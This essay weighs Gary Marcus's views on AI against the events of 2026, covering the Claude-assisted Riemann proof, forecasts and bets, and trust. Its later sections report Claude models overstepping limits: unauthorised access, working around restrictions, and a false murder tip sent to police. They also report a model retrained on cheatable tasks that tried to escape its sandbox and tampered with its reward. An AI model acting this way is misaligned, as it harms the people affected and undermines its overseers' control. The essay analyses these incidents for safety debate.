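The most famous result came on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, says that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. This limits, as tightly as possible, how irregularly the prime numbers are spread out. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that there was no paper, only source code for Lean. Lean's kernel is a small program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules.

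The proof has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that he compiled all the files, ran them through the kernel again and used a second, independently written kernel to check everything the theorems depend on. He found no errors. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude*, published two days after the announcement, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said that people were misreading it. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and as far as Marcus could tell, current AI could not have done it alone. If AGI had arrived, nobody would have needed the mathematician. Claude had also relied on Lean, which Marcus describes as a symbolic system, and on mathlib, a library of more than two million lines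 of formal mathematics that people had built over many years. Biology and business have nothing like it, and answers there are much harder to verify. The result reminded him of Deep Blue's 1997 chess victory, a spectacular use of brute force that did not generalise to much else.

Marcus was probably right that Claude needed Alpöge. In August, Claude had been asked to attack the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic says Claude could not resolve it, but the attempt produced a new result about the Riemann zeta function. Alpöge says he guided the later work to the right setting, but also that Claude far outpaced him near the end. Marcus also complained that the proof was 250,000 pages long and hardly elegant, but this complaint began to go out of date almost immediately. Rubinstein's page includes a shortened proof from 25 November.

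The general claim that AI needs guidance to do mathematics had already failed in October. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large batch of results from an unreleased model. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of them came from one prompt to one AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems. The model solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%, using about three hours of computing per result. At least three of the results are at the level of a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics. People still chose the problems, and the model made no progress on more than nine-tenths of the roughly 4,000 they gave it, but no expert guided it through the proofs.

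The Deep Blue comparison is harder to judge. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also used it in Scientific American, about another proof, on the equations of fluid motion, but he meant that the proof was a turning point. It doesn't work well as a technical comparison, since Deep Blue could only play chess and the model that disproved Erdős's conjecture was a general one. Marcus's point about verification is much stronger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, makes almost the same distinction. In a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". But Yudkowsky thinks that includes improving AI itself, so he finds the range of testable problems large enough to be frightening.

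### Is a language model with a proof checker a hybrid?

By Marcus's past usage, a system that uses Lean is a hybrid. He counted AlphaGo as one because of its tree search, Google Search because it combines networks with a symbolic database of facts, and OpenAI's cube-solving robot hand because a conventional algorithm worked out the moves. Lean is at least as symbolic as any of these. Mathlib looks very like the store of structured, abstract knowledge that he asked for in 2020, and it succeeded with mathematics, a subject that people can state exactly. An earlier attempt to build such a store for common sense, the CYC project, began in 1984 and took thousands of person-years, and most people who know of it consider it a failure.

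But this definition is so broad that Marcus could hardly be wrong. Practically all neural networks run on ordinary symbolic software, as he points out, and a chatbot with a calculator would qualify. A more useful test is what a system loses without its symbolic part. AlphaGo plays worse without tree search, while a language model without Lean seems to lose mainly certainty that its proofs are correct. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from August 2026, presents results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the model found the solutions using about $2,000 worth of computing in total, people wrote them up with its help, and the model translated them into Lean only afterwards. Leech and colleagues report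 that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three of the results within days and repaired fourteen others, so the certainty is useful, but most of the proofs did not depend on Lean.

The Riemann proof is better evidence for Marcus's view. Nobody could have checked 17 million lines by hand, and in an argument that long Lean may well have caught mistakes that would have misled Claude. The October results are also in some doubt, because OpenAI published its prompts and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of them, and the model may have run a good deal of code along the way.

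One of Marcus's own arguments counts most against him. In 2020 he cited people's ability to learn formal logic and write computer programs as evidence that brains can manipulate symbols. Claude writes millions of lines of valid Lean code. By the same reasoning, a neural network can manipulate symbols too, and it learned to do so through training.

Marcus wrote in 2020 that a network might contain something that works just like variables and rules without its designers knowing, and that the only way to find out was to look inside. If researchers found such machinery, it would be "a victory not only for neural networks but also for symbol-manipulation". They may yet find it, which would mean that he was right about what intelligence requires. But he advised engineers to build the symbols in, and they don't seem to have needed to for most of the mathematics of 2026.

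## How soon did Marcus expect human-level AI, and what would make it trustworthy?

Marcus expected human-level AI around the middle of this century or later, and thought people could trust it only once it had common sense. AI has since advanced much faster than he expected. His warnings about trust have proved more accurate than his timeline, although the AI safety researchers he disagreed with explain the most serious incidents of 2026 better than he does.

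### At least twice Kurzweil's wait

Both interviews covered the singularity, but Marcus's clearest forecast from those years is in an October 2013 *New Yorker* article, which the technology blog 33rd Square quotes at length. Marcus wrote that Kurzweil thought human-level AI was less than two decades away. "My estimate is at least double that," he wrote, because programmers had made so little progress on common sense. But he thought that before 2100 machines would probably be smarter than people at "just about everything", including mathematics, engineering, science and medicine.

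Marcus expected human-level AI no earlier than about 2045 or 2053, and probably before 2100. The 2045 date comes from doubling the sixteen years between 2013 and 2029, Kurzweil's usual date for human-level AI. The 2053 date comes from doubling a wait of two decades from 2013.

Marcus therefore thought human-level AI was possible but doubted the predicted date. He wrote that, in one sense, enthusiasts and sceptics disagree only about timing. That is true of him and Kurzweil, but not of a sceptic like Chomsky, who thinks the necessary science doesn't exist.

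In October 2019, a month after the second interview with Danaylov, Lex Fridman asked Marcus whether people would one day face a singularity. In *Gary Marcus*, their conversation on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Marcus said that progress looked linear to him, while Kurzweil saw it as exponential, and that in some areas it was close to zero, "but it's all gonna happen".

The date depends heavily on whether progress is exponential or linear. Suppose machines can do 1% of what people can. If that share doubles every year, they reach 100% within seven years, but if it grows by one percentage point a year, they need 99 years. Both curves stand at 2% after the first year, so it is hard to tell early on which one machines are following.

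Marcus also told Fridman that intelligence can't be reduced to one number. He said machines already beat most people at mathematics and games but were far behind his five-year-old in understanding language. A lack of common sense was holding them back, because a machine can't follow a story about someone running out of water without the basic knowledge that people drink when they are thirsty. He expected different abilities to arrive at different times, in a change that was neither wholly gradual nor sudden. He thought physical understanding might well come before psychological understanding, since a robot can experiment on a bottle but no one will let it pinch people to see how they react. Fridman replied that human behaviour might be easier to learn because so much of it is already in digital form. His guess has turned out better so far, as language models learned a great deal about people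 from text while household robots were still struggling with objects.

### The wagers

Marcus has backed his doubts by offering public bets, which makes them easier to check than most forecasts about AI. At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk tweeted that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet him that it would not. Two years later, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged that forecast too, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk accepted neither offer. He would have lost the second bet, because 2025 ended without any machine smarter than people across the board.

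Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to a bet, on 30 December 2024. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks at three levels of difficulty:

| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
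| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check |

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The books, screenplays and discoveries must come with little or no human involvement. One system need not do everything, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide and can give credit for a task nobody has tried if AI could do it at a modest cost, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. The bet excludes tasks that need a robot.

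If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Each has promised to donate his own sum whatever happens, so in effect the winner directs all $22,000. At these odds, the bet is worth making for Brundage only if he thinks he has more than a 20/22 chance of winning, or about 91%. Marcus needs only a chance above about 9%, so we can infer little about his confidence from his willingness to bet. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance.

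The bet has about a year left, and Brundage's chances look much better than they did. The judges might well accept the best of OpenAI's October results in mathematics as Nobel-calibre, though they would have to decide whether mathematics counts as science. Converting proofs looks within reach too, but the agreed test is strict. An AI must convert the proofs of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, all resting on results already in the formal libraries, and get every one right.

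Brundage wins only if AI manages at least eight of the ten tasks. If the judges find no Pulitzer-calibre book and no Oscar-calibre screenplay, AI must manage all the others, including writing obituaries without inventing facts and long programs without bugs. A commenter on the post pointed out that hardly any people could do the hardest tasks either. Marcus could therefore win in 2027 even if AI had reached the level of an ordinary person in everything else. A win for Brundage would mean more, since both men agreed that eight tasks out of ten would be strong evidence of AGI's generality. It would also come at least seventeen years earlier than Marcus estimated in 2013.

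Marcus's forecasts for 2029 are more cautious. According to *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* on the prediction market Manifold, he expects that human experts will still far outclass AI in plenty of jobs, that some occupations of 2025 will have disappeared, and that driverless taxis will be common but available in fewer than half of the world's major cities. He also expects "pure" language models to still make things up and commit stupid errors, but allows that other designs may do better. That exception makes the forecast hard to test, since he counts so many systems as hybrids. Fortune's *Gary Marcus* archive includes an April 2026 article of his, with a title ending in "(yet)", that gives nine reasons why AI isn't going to take your job.

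### Has AI outrun him?

The case against Marcus's timing starts from the claim that AI has now done things sceptics used to call impossible. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) writes that twenty years ago even his most conservative colleagues would have agreed that it was time to panic once AI agents broke out of containment, conspired to hack websites and solved major mathematical problems. By September 2026 Aaronson thought that "the wild prophecies have come true", and he had lost patience with people who responded to each new feat by naming another that AI had not yet managed.

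The Riemann proof came two months later. A week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035, according to a comment by Yudkowsky that Mowshowitz quotes. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists other results from the same ten days in November, including a candidate framework for quantising gravity and combinatorial problems that a 16-year-old solved with a custom AI system on a laptop.

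Aaronson's complaint that Marcus moves the goalposts is only partly fair, because Marcus wrote down his ten tasks in advance and let somebody else judge them. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that methods that depend on checking answers would help mathematics more than other fields, and that has happened. Forecasters much less sceptical than Marcus were wrong about the date of the Riemann proof by nine years.

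But his expectation of linear progress has held up badly. He told Fridman in 2019 that reading was "completely outside the current technology", and within a few years language models built on that technology were answering questions about long documents. He expected machines to overtake people in mathematics, among other fields, some time before 2100, and they have already come a long way toward doing so. Kurzweil's date of 2029 now looks more accurate than 2045 or later.

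None of this proves that AGI is here. VentureBeat's reporter thinks we are not yet in a singularity, because people still set the agenda and have to make sense of the results. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read AI newsletter, is alarmed by the pace. He thinks superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year if trends continue, but adds in *AI #195*, "We also might not." Marcus may still be right that the last part of the progress toward AGI is slow, but he can no longer support that with the record of slow progress he relied on in 2013.

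### Three gaps

Marcus's argument about trust does not depend on when human-level AI arrives, since people may rely on a machine long before it is intelligent. He and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made this argument in *Rebooting AI* in 2019. They describe a chasm between what people think AI can do and what it can actually do, and Danaylov listed "the AI chasms" next to "trusting AI" among the topics for that year's interview. Marcus and Davis trace the chasm to three gaps.

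The gullibility gap is our tendency to believe a machine has a mind because it behaves a little like a person. In the 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA, a program that imitated a therapist largely by turning people's statements into questions. Some users confided in it even though it didn't understand anything they said.

The illusory progress gap is mistaking success on an easy problem for success on a hard one. In January 2018, programs from Microsoft and Alibaba scored slightly above people on a reading test, and headlines announced that machines could now read better than humans. But the programs could copy the answers from the passage. Marcus makes the same criticism when he compares the Riemann proof with Deep Blue.

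The robustness gap is the difference between a system that works some of the time and one that works reliably. A driverless car that copes with a clear motorway may fail in a snowstorm or when a police officer waves it through a red light. Long tasks make the problem worse. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. People rarely notice this from a demonstration, which shows one successful run.

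Marcus's point about the robustness gap has held up best. Language models have made the gullibility gap harder to define, since they understand much of what people tell them. His examples of illusory progress in language have mostly become real progress. But in November 2026 Marcus still thought AI was not trustworthy enough for many applications, and few engineers would let an agent run a hospital or a power station unsupervised.

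To make AI trustworthy, Marcus and Davis wanted engineers to build it with the same discipline as a bridge or a lift, using backup systems, safety margins and thorough testing. They also wanted it to have common sense, which they thought a machine needs before it can follow even a simple moral rule.

### Asimov's laws and the paperclip machine

Isaac Asimov gave the robots in his stories three laws. A robot must not injure a person or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with that law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. These look like the symbolic rules that Marcus favours, but a programmer can't simply type them in, because the robot has to know what counts as harm. It has to know, for example, that a surgeon's cut isn't harm in the relevant sense, even though the same cut from a stranger would be. The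 clause about doing nothing is even harder to follow. A robot in a kitchen has to see that a child is reaching for the handle of a pan, predict that the pan will fall, and know that hot oil burns. Without common sense about bodies, objects and people's intentions, it can break the first law without detecting anything wrong.

Marcus and Davis gave a similar answer to the paperclip maximiser. In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment, people tell a superintelligent machine to make paperclips, and it turns the whole world into paperclips, people included. Marcus and Davis doubted that a machine could be clever enough to take over the world yet lack the common sense to realise that nobody wanted this. They thought the real danger came from less capable machines with too much power and too little understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*, Marcus (2014) had already said that the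 existential threat was many decades off and that he worried more about how much control people were handing to automated systems.

AI safety researchers reply that knowing what people want is different from wanting it. A con artist understands his victims and uses that understanding against them. Bostrom's machine might know that its makers never meant it to dismantle them, but its goal would still be to make paperclips. More common sense would only help it predict who might try to switch it off. On this view, engineers have to solve the separate problem of making a system care about what people want.

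This reply succeeds as an argument against Marcus and Davis, though it doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. Marcus had himself reported a version of the worry that doesn't depend on the machine being stupid. His 2013 article, written less than a year after he and Danaylov discussed "friendly" AI, described James Barrat's book *Our Final Invention*, which drew on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and that a machine can't reach its goal if someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently capable system will seek resources and protect itself whatever its goal. His example was a chess-playing robot that might also want to build a spaceship. Marcus thought then that no one could simply dismiss such risks. Giving machines more common sense would not remove them.

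### Missing common sense or wrong aims?

Real cases bearing on the argument emerged in 2026. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude models exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to get around limits on a tool. Anthropic calls their real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the cases were forms of what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping.

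The incident that best supports Marcus's diagnosis happened on 18 July. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, it found a police form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

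This is close to the trouble with Asimov's laws. The engineers listed kinds of harm, and the model did one they hadn't listed, which any sensible adult would have known to avoid. But Claude probably had the knowledge, since a current language model can explain why nobody should send the police a false tip about a murder. Claude failed to use that knowledge in the middle of a dull task, and "a lack of common sense" describes this failure only loosely.

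The workarounds fit his diagnosis less well, because a model has to understand a fee or a tool limit well enough to find a way around it. The summer's more serious incidents also fit it less well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and another in which the UK's AI Security Institute saw Claude Mythos 5 take unauthorised actions on the live internet. After a preliminary investigation, Anthropic attributes the incidents to motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal.

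Anthropic then tested one possible cause by training a large model further on 80 environments in which models could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, the retrained model tried to break out of its isolated computing environment, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward function, and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training did not go nearly as far. The extra training presumably changed what the model was trying to do while leaving its knowledge of the world much as it was. This is good evidence for the safety researchers' diagnosis, although the scenarios were simulated and Anthropic doesn't think cheating in training is the only cause.

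Even the summer incidents partly support Marcus's view. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access when it did, and in one case the fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model that understood its situation better might have stopped. The models were also pursuing an assigned task too hard, not grand ambitions of their own, which makes them more like a modest paperclip maximiser than a rebel.

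A third diagnosis is that the most capable models mostly fail at random. Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Says AI Is Too Stupid to Be Dangerous. Critics Disagree* (2026) describes a paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, that splits models' errors into bias, which pushes a model the same wrong way every time, and variance, the scatter between one attempt and the next. As tasks got harder and chains of reasoning longer, variance made up more of the error. That supports Marcus's worry about robustness, though alignment researchers dispute the comforting conclusion some people draw from it. Random failure is also a poor explanation for the summer's break-ins, because breaking into a computer system takes many steps in the same direction. Wrong aims explain those incidents better, while the false tip looks more like a lapse of judgement.

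### Who should check?

Marcus has adopted some of the safety researchers' vocabulary. In *LLMs* (June 2025), he called language models dishonest, unpredictable and potentially dangerous, and asked whether anyone would ever be able to control them. He now proposes regulation as the practical answer.

On 29 September 2026, the day technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, Marcus gave an interview that PBS News published as *Self-regulation 'not enough' for AI safety, Gary Marcus says* (2026). A week later, he warned on Fox Business that AI would cost lives and that the White House's reliance on companies to police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable, according to Moriarty's *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* (2026).

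Marcus (2026), in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, also rejects the idea that lawsuits could replace regulation. He agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause, but he thinks liability is pointless without suitable rules. That is a little strong, since courts can apply existing law to new products. But a lawsuit usually follows the damage, and some of the damage he fears would be too large for any company to pay for.

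His case for regulation holds whether the problem is bad judgement or bad aims, because a company under pressure to release a product may miss one as easily as the other. Anthropic admits that its human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when the company told them, more than eleven weeks after Claude sent it. Still, self-regulation achieved something, since the company did tell the police and turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

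Trump objects that the United States can't risk losing its lead over China. Anthropic, a company Marcus wants to regulate, holds a position closer to his than one might expect. It says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way to coordinate the pace of AI development across the industry, and that this requires government as well as companies.
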